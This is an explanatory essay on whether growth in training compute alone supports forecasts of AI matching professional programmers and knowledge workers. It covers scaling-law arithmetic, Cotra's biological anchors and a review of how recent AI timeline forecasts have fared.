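# Does growth in compute alone justify predicting that AI will match professional programmers and knowledge workers?

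## What the question means: compute, scaling laws and professional work

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Adding or multiplying two numbers is one FLOP. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has grown at a fairly regular pace. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. Many forecasters extend this trend, estimate what level of ability goes with a given amount of compute, and use the result to predict when AI will match programmers, analysts and other people who work mainly at a screen.

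Whether growth in compute alone justifies the prediction depends a good deal on what "compute alone" and "match" mean. Some arithmetic makes both terms easier to define.

### Where the compute goes

A language model uses a long list of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Training compute is the computation used to produce one finished model. Most of it has traditionally gone to pre-training, in which the model predicts existing text token by token and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. Estimates of training compute also include later stages when outsiders know about them. The main later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer.

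Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Research compute is what a developer uses for experiments, excluding the final training run and serving customers.

Research compute is large and easy to overlook. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose shares could be calculated from their stock-market filings. Final runs probably account for a larger share of actual FLOP than of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy. Some of the remaining money also went to generating synthetic training data or to models that were never released. Inference cost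 OpenAI a further $1.8 billion in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

Developers often keep training compute to themselves, but anyone who knows a model's size and how much text went into it can estimate the figure:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count, omitting a smaller term that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. Inference needs only the forward pass,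 so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, as JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives step by step.

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind designed it to use the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate is about 2% off. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the estimate is an eighth too low. Neither error matters much to a forecast that spans several powers of ten. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, a training run of Chinchilla's size would now cost roughly a million dollars. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5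 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

Newer mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Epoch AI counts only those parameters when applying the rule. The rule fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model may write out long attempts at a task before any parameter changes.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or another score to compute, model size or data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities was e⁻², or about 14%.

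Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found three power laws, each of which holds when the other ingredients are not the bottleneck:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss. N and D are parameters and tokens as before, except that N excludes the table that turns tokens into numbers, and C is training compute, spent as efficiently as possible. N₀ (about 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters), D₀ (5.4 × 10¹³ tokens) and C₀ (roughly 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP) are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, and they change with how text is split into tokens. The important values are the exponents, which are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by about 3.4%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes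 the returns to model size and data as a few percent less loss per doubling.

The trends also held over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the upper end. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model's shape hardly mattered either, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss. If this is right, forecasters can estimate how well the next model of this type will predict text without knowing much about its shape.

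Their advice on how to spend a compute budget held up less well. For ten times the compute, they suggested a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to how Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training, which did not suit shorter runs, and partly to the small size of the earlier models. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the size and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

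Their formula for the loss is the one most later work starts from:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because no predictor could guess every next word of human writing. A / N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and B / D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

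Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and refitted the curve. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The correction supports the main result, because the new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter instead of about 70. DeepMind had used a ratio of 20 for Chinchilla, and its other two methods supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the analysis in other ways and also supported the original guidance.

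### What it costs to halve the loss

Training can lower only the reducible loss, the part above E. For a compute budget C = 6ND, the lowest loss comes from growing model size N as C^(β/(α+β)) and training text D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink in proportion to C^−(αβ/(α+β)). With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

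If compute grows fourfold a year, a 90-fold increase takes log 90 / log 4 ≈ 3.2 years. Fourfold is the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for recent growth, which runs from four to six. The answer is somewhat sensitive to that, and about as sensitive to whose exponents one uses:

| Exponents from | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
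| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 90× | 3.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | about 49× | 2.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |

(Kaplan's compute law would give a factor of about a million. But that formula has no floor, so the million-fold increase halves the entire loss, which is a much taller order.)

Halving the reducible loss seems to bring little improvement for the compute it takes. For Chinchilla's size and data, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Halving that part lowers the total to 1.90 and raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token from 13.9% to 15.0%. This gain of about one percentage point takes fifty or ninety times the compute.

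The effect of halving reducible loss looks different when a task needs many correct tokens in a row. Fogelson and colleagues use an idealised model in which an answer is right only if every token is, and each token succeeds independently. The chance of a correct T-token answer is then e^(−T × reducible loss). With Chinchilla's figures, the chance of a correct ten-token answer rises from 21% to 46% when the reducible loss halves. Real answers don't quite fit this model, partly because most questions can be answered well in many different wordings. But the example shows why two people can form opposite impressions from the same scaling law. The law predicts loss, and most of the argument is about the further assumption needed to get from loss to useful work.

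The formulas also assume a fixed method. Their constants apply to one type of model, one training procedure and one kind of text, and developers keep changing all three. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, from better methods or better data; algorithmic progress is the part that comes from methods. The rate of each is disputed. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress. If training compute quadruples while better software halves the compute needed for a given capability, effective compute grows eightfold. (Fogelson and colleagues use the term more broadly and also multiply by the gains from cheaper hardware.) Some methods are scale-dependent innovations, meaning that their efficiency gain grows with training compute. This makes it hard to credit compute and methods separately,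 because the methods deliver their full gain only with large amounts of compute.

### Three readings of "compute alone"

On the strict reading, compute grows while methods and data stay fixed. This is harsher than the conditions the scaling laws describe, because their favourable curves assume a growing supply of fresh text of similar quality. If a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that even an infinitely large model would remove only about 52% of the reducible loss, because the penalty for limited data would remain. A fairer version of the strict reading lets the supply of text grow and fixes only the methods and the kind of data. But it still assumes that developers learn nothing new, so it is more useful for estimating how much compute, methods and data each contributed to past progress than for predicting the next few years.

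The predictor reading makes a weaker claim about causes. On this reading, compute is the best single predictor of AI ability because the other inputs have grown along with it. Epoch AI similarly summarizes the trend by saying that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. A forecaster who reasons this way doesn't need to know which of the three caused the improvement, as long as they keep growing together. But when compute and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, a line fitted through the years attributes the effects of both to compute, and no amount of data from the same period can separate them.

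The inputs to AI progress do not always grow together. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 when experiments are included. Capability and training compute can also grow at different rates. The leading score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (these work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Training compute has followed a single trend of fivefold annual growth since 2020, so that trend alone gave no reason to expect capability to rise faster.

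On the root-cause reading, compute is the underlying cause even of better methods, because labs use it to run the experiments that find them. The spending figures from Denain and Wu fit this, as does Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential before a lab commits to a long and costly run. But heavy spending on experiments does not show that twice as many would yield twice the ideas. A shortage of good researchers or time might be the main constraint.

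If the root-cause reading is right, forecasters should extrapolate all the compute a developer can use, not just the compute of final training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the fivefold growth of training runs. Individual companies can expand their compute faster than the industry does. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

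The three readings differ on what would happen if the world's supply of AI chips stopped growing tomorrow. The strict reading implies that gains from scale would soon end, but it implies nothing about gains from better methods. The root-cause reading implies that better methods would also stop appearing, perhaps after a delay. The predictor reading gives no basis for a forecast, because nothing similar has happened in the years the trend covers.

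### Four meanings of "match professionals"

In the narrowest sense, matching professionals means that AI can finish checkable tasks of a given length. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the work. Evaluators establish this time for each task, record which tasks the AI completes, fit a curve of success against length, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

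Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model that comes closest to linking scaling laws to work. In it, a task has n steps and the AI fails each one with a small probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability q is about −log(q) / ε steps. At a 50% success rate, an error rate of 1% per step allows 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.5% allows about 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the AI can complete. If error per step falls in proportion to reducible loss, that doubling requires the same 90-fold increase in compute. The success rate matters as much as the task length, because employers would not keep an employee who failed half of all assignments.

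Fogelson and colleagues also give an example of two software engineers who use the same models. The first checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that stretch. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the AI still completes acceptably often. As models improve, the second engineer can hand over longer and longer tasks, but the first engineer's success rate levels off near 100%, so the first could honestly report a plateau.

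Matching professionals could instead mean that expert graders judge AI's work equal to that of professionals. The graders would compare reports, spreadsheets or legal memos produced by both, ideally without knowing which is which. This method can be used for work that has no answer key, but the results depend on the graders' taste and attention. It also requires someone to write a clear brief beforehand, which in many jobs is a large part of the work.

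A third standard is whether a company prefers AI to its human programmers. This standard is messier than the others because it depends on price, speed, liability, the cost of checking the output and what staff know about the firm but haven't written down. A company could reach this point before graders see equal quality, if the AI is cheap enough that slightly worse work is still a good deal. It could also reach it much later. Inference compute matters here in a way it doesn't for the other standards, because a model that needs vast amounts of it to produce an excellent program may satisfy every grader and still cost too much to replace the programmers. Preference for AI is also different from uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. A firm whose programmers work three times as fast may want to keep all of them, or hire more.

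The broadest meaning is that AI outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI would not meet this standard if it fell short in even one of them, however high its average across occupations. Programming is probably a poor guide to the rest, because a computer can run a program and test whether it works, and reinforcement learning requires that kind of test. There is no such test for a negotiation, or for advice whose quality becomes clear only years later.

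## The case for predicting from compute, and how such forecasts have fared

The case for predicting from compute is older than the scaling laws. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page qualitative essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject by a wide margin.

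His explanation is mostly economic. The cost of computation keeps falling, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were constant. If it were, the obvious way to improve a program would be to add human expertise. But over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake those built on expertise. In chess, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

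Sutton chose these examples with hindsight, and all of them have a clear test of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. Methods still matter in his account, because someone had to find forms of search and learning that scale. He also notes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas such as convolution. His argument can guide researchers' choice of methods, but a forecast would also need dates and amounts of compute, which he doesn't give.

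Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) came closer to one. The essayist Gwern wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. What Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all of it. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind and which is an early form of the root-cause reading. In the weak version, compute matters mainly as a tool for finding the right algorithms piece by piece.

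### Four premises

With professional work as the target, the argument runs like this:

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings the skills that professionals use.
3. Compute will keep growing for years.
4. Professional ability lies within the range that this growth will cover.

The scaling laws directly support the claim about loss, at least over the range that researchers have measured. Forecasters usually support the claim about compute growth by pointing to the trend itself and to the data centres that companies plan to build. The inference from loss to skill needs further argument, and Gwern gives a good one.

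Gwern measures loss in bits per character. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Once it has learned which letters are common, it needs about 5, and with a decent vocabulary it needs 3 or 4. At around 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The later gains are tiny in bits, but they include most of what a reader cares about. Anyone would notice the difference between a model that picks "he" or "she" at random and one that always picks correctly, yet Gwern estimates that picking correctly lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Knowing that ice cream hardens in a freezer lowers it by far less. The gap between 2 bits and 0.7 could therefore include a great deal of common sense and reasoning, and Gwern argues that a model which closed it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

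Gwern admits that this reasoning had long struck him as a bit of a magic trick. The training might have needed more text than exists, or networks might have gone on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 largely persuaded him, but it did not tell him which skills arrive at which loss. He calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute would lower GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. As for what abilities that would bring, he didn't know and knew of nobody who did. (He also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss. But his figure for GPT-2 is in bits and the one for GPT-3 appears to use natural logarithms, as the scaling laws do. On a common scale the drop is about a quarter, which if anything makes the jump in ability more striking.)

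A sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, raises this problem. Enthusiasts expect the next affordable increase in scale to bring a meaningful gain in intelligence because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. But to forecast a date, they also need some idea of when scaling will get close enough to the level they care about, and an argument about perfect prediction can't supply that.

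### Computers as powerful as a brain

The oldest approach is to estimate how much computing the human brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs around 100 instructions per detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had about a thirtieth of that power when it played chess. He thought this was consistent with his estimate, since it seemed plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth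 as efficient at chess as at the things it evolved to do.

To predict when such a machine would arrive, Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and found that it would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He used a price threshold because an artificial mind makes little economic sense if a person is cheaper. *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book from the same period, opens with the claim that computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. His evidence was the history of his own field. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers worked on computers that ran about a million instructions a second, and their progress stalled. In the 1990s the computing power available to them doubled every year, and they soon had robots that could drive across the country and programs that could recognise speech.

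Moravec's earlier dates were much too soon. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he concluded that the electronics industry could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reported that his estimate of the brain's power had risen from 10¹² operations a second in the early 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, while his date had slipped to about 2030. The dates are not fully comparable, however, because the early forecast assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded, and the last one assumed a personal computer.

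The last version of Moravec's forecast looks good as a prediction about hardware. A top gaming graphics card now does roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second and costs a few thousand dollars. But Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one takes vastly more computation. A card of that speed would need over 180 years to train Chinchilla. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside the robot, but training Grok 4 at that speed would still take about 160 years. He also assumed very efficient programs without putting a number on software progress.

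The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed and memory by around 2020, and that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Kurzweil thought machines would also need better algorithms and a way to acquire knowledge automatically. The nine years between his two dates allow some time to develop these, but he based the dates mainly on the growth of computing power.

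### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what it would take to train something like a brain. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI whose impact is at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She defined this more precisely as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, which is a more demanding standard than matching a programmer.

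Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains why Ajeya Cotra built her forecast around compute. Many deep-learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power. Compute had also grown about ten-billionfold since 2010, far more than algorithmic efficiency, which had improved 44-fold since 2012. Compute can also be measured in a standard unit, unlike data or algorithms.

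Cotra then asked how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. She answered the first question with six comparisons to biology. One counts the operations a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and another counts those performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The other four start from the brain's processing speed. They set the model's size by either the usual proportions of neural networks or the number of bytes in the human genome, then use scaling laws to estimate how much training the model would need.

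The result depends heavily on the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is a property of training and differs from the time horizon that evaluators measure today. Feedback arrives within about a second when a model predicts the next word, but might take months when it learns to run a company. Cotra considered short horizons of up to 1,000 seconds, medium ones of up to about 12 days, and long ones of up to about 32 years.

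| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
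| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The dates come from a crude calculation that starts from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes effective compute grows at a constant rate.

In her own calculation, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Because she expected these trends to level off, her dates were later than those in the 3.6× column. She put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and gave 2050 as her median.

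Two years later she moved the median to about 2040. The main reason she gave was that she had lowered the bar. She now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to the rest. The revision is not evidence that compute had grown faster than expected.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examines why the original date was wrong. Cotra's inputs, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox later checked Davidson's version against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Both forecasters had come close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive because their predictions implied today's giant data centres. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%. On a logarithmic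 scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the underestimate in compute growth.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a kind of model that nobody has trained. She said she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's, where researchers had already found the simplest gains.

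The growth rate affected the forecasts more than the strange-looking anchors did, though the anchors had drawn much of the criticism. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it takes less than thirteen years to cross the thirteen orders of magnitude between a human lifetime and all of evolution. The date for the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, moves from 2041 to 2031. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

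Crox's figure for the growth of raw compute alone also happens to be 3.6-fold a year. The 3.6× column therefore also gives the forecast on the strict reading, which holds algorithms at their 2020 level. It puts the medium-horizon anchor ten years later than the full calculation does. With Epoch AI's more recent estimate of fivefold growth in training compute, the strict forecast would be about 2036.

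Astral Codex Ten concludes that AI's improvement since 2020 has come from compute, and that Cotra was mostly right to bet on smooth, measurable progress. The second conclusion is fair, but the first is hard to reconcile with the growth rates in the same post, where algorithms supply nearly half of the growth in effective compute. It is also too early to count the corrected date as a success, because 2030 hasn't arrived. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but they could all be wrong.

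The human-lifetime anchor has already failed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the anchor, yet economic growth is nowhere near 20% a year. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, so its failure does little to weaken the forecast as a whole. But it shows that a plausible comparison with the brain can be wrong by an unknown amount, and nobody yet knows whether the anchors that require more compute are any better.

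Two of Cotra's early critics were partly right. The blogger Nostalgebraist said the model amounted to little more than the assumption that chips would keep improving, and added briefly that its forecast for algorithms was thinly supported. The second criticism turned out to matter more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, probably before 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not happened so far, but Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast date was too late.

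### Orders of magnitude and trend lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave algorithms the same weight as compute from the start. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that each multiplies effective compute by about 3.2 a year. Together they increase it tenfold a year, very close to the rate Crox later reported. To this he added "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. He called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive by 2027.

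Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and he set his target level by expecting another jump of that size by 2027. According to a *Summary of Situational Awareness*, GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 10 to 100. Together, these gains amount to between 4.3 and 6 orders of magnitude. Four more years at his projected rate would add only 4 orders of magnitude, so unhobbling would have to make up the difference.

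The arithmetic is reasonable, but the comparison with school levels is weak support for his forecast. A model can pass university exams and still fail at things a competent office junior does without thinking, and a FLOP count doesn't show that a professional is one jump above a high-school student. His rate of algorithmic progress is also less certain than it looks. The best data behind it came from image classification, as Cotra's did, yet his annual factor is 3.2 and hers was about 1.3. The date he predicted is still a year away.

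In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more inference compute, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The first three use compute at different stages, while scaffolding is mostly engineering. Todd projected AI's abilities by extending existing capability trends to the end of 2026, and didn't estimate a compute requirement.

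None of these modern forecasts used raw compute alone. Cotra's came closest, and its largest error was in the part that wasn't compute. These forecasts give data even less attention than algorithms. Cotra treated data mainly as something that raises the compute requirement, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from the forecasting group AI Futures also states its requirement for automated coding in effective compute. Forecasts based purely on compute are older ones, like Moravec's.

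### How recent forecasts have fared

A forecast that came true, or that underestimated progress, is evidence about predicting from compute only if the forecaster relied on compute. Many of the forecasts people now cite as evidence were based on other trends or on expert judgement.

The broadest scorecard covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the slowest, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. (The aggressive AI 2027 scenario also did well by his account, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.)

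| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
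| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd's own record is mixed. Of his formal forecasts, three fell within the range he gave and two were far too slow. His forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He badly underestimated progress in mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. However, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Progress on tests, and even revenue, exceeded expectations while the wider economy changed little, which makes it harder to infer professional ability directly from test results.

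He gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in score from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

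Neither mistake was about the amount of compute, and its steady growth gave no sign of the acceleration. Todd would have done better to trust the newer capability trend, but that is different from predicting from compute. The company leaders' good record is ambiguous too. Many of them believe in scaling, but they also see unreleased models and know what their researchers are working on, and the scorecard doesn't show which of these helped.

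Compute also doesn't easily explain why forecasters change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved their AGI timelines later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, while the long-run trend in training compute showed no such reversal.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also reviews a newer forecast, from January 2026. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success on software tasks from the evaluator METR, where she now works. She predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

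On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she works out the task length that each trend would have implied for the end of 2026. A doubling time of 212 days, the average for 2019 to 2025, gives about 16 hours. The pace since 2024, a doubling every 118 days, gives 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone gives 54, so the choice of period changes the answer more than threefold. All three calculations extend the record of task lengths without using a figure for compute, so they can show that progress was fast but not that compute caused it.

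Her verdict on the January forecast was also less certain than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from barely any progress to well past her year-end prediction. Only 19 of METR's tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and for 14 of those the human time was an estimate. The model's results on those 19 tasks are better evidence. It solved 14 of them at least once, but only four every time.

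### Why one panel still expects 2050

Forecasters still expect AI to take much longer to handle the whole of professional work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

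Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. Without that condition the midpoint comes later. The experts' median answers put a 50% chance at 2050 and 75% at 2065, if it happens this century. An overall probability of one-half corresponds to 62.5% on that scale, which falls at roughly 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

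The panel's near-term record is poor. When the survey opened, the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030. Even at the slow doubling time of 212 days, the horizon would grow from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours in under ten months, so the 2030 forecast implied a sharp slowdown.

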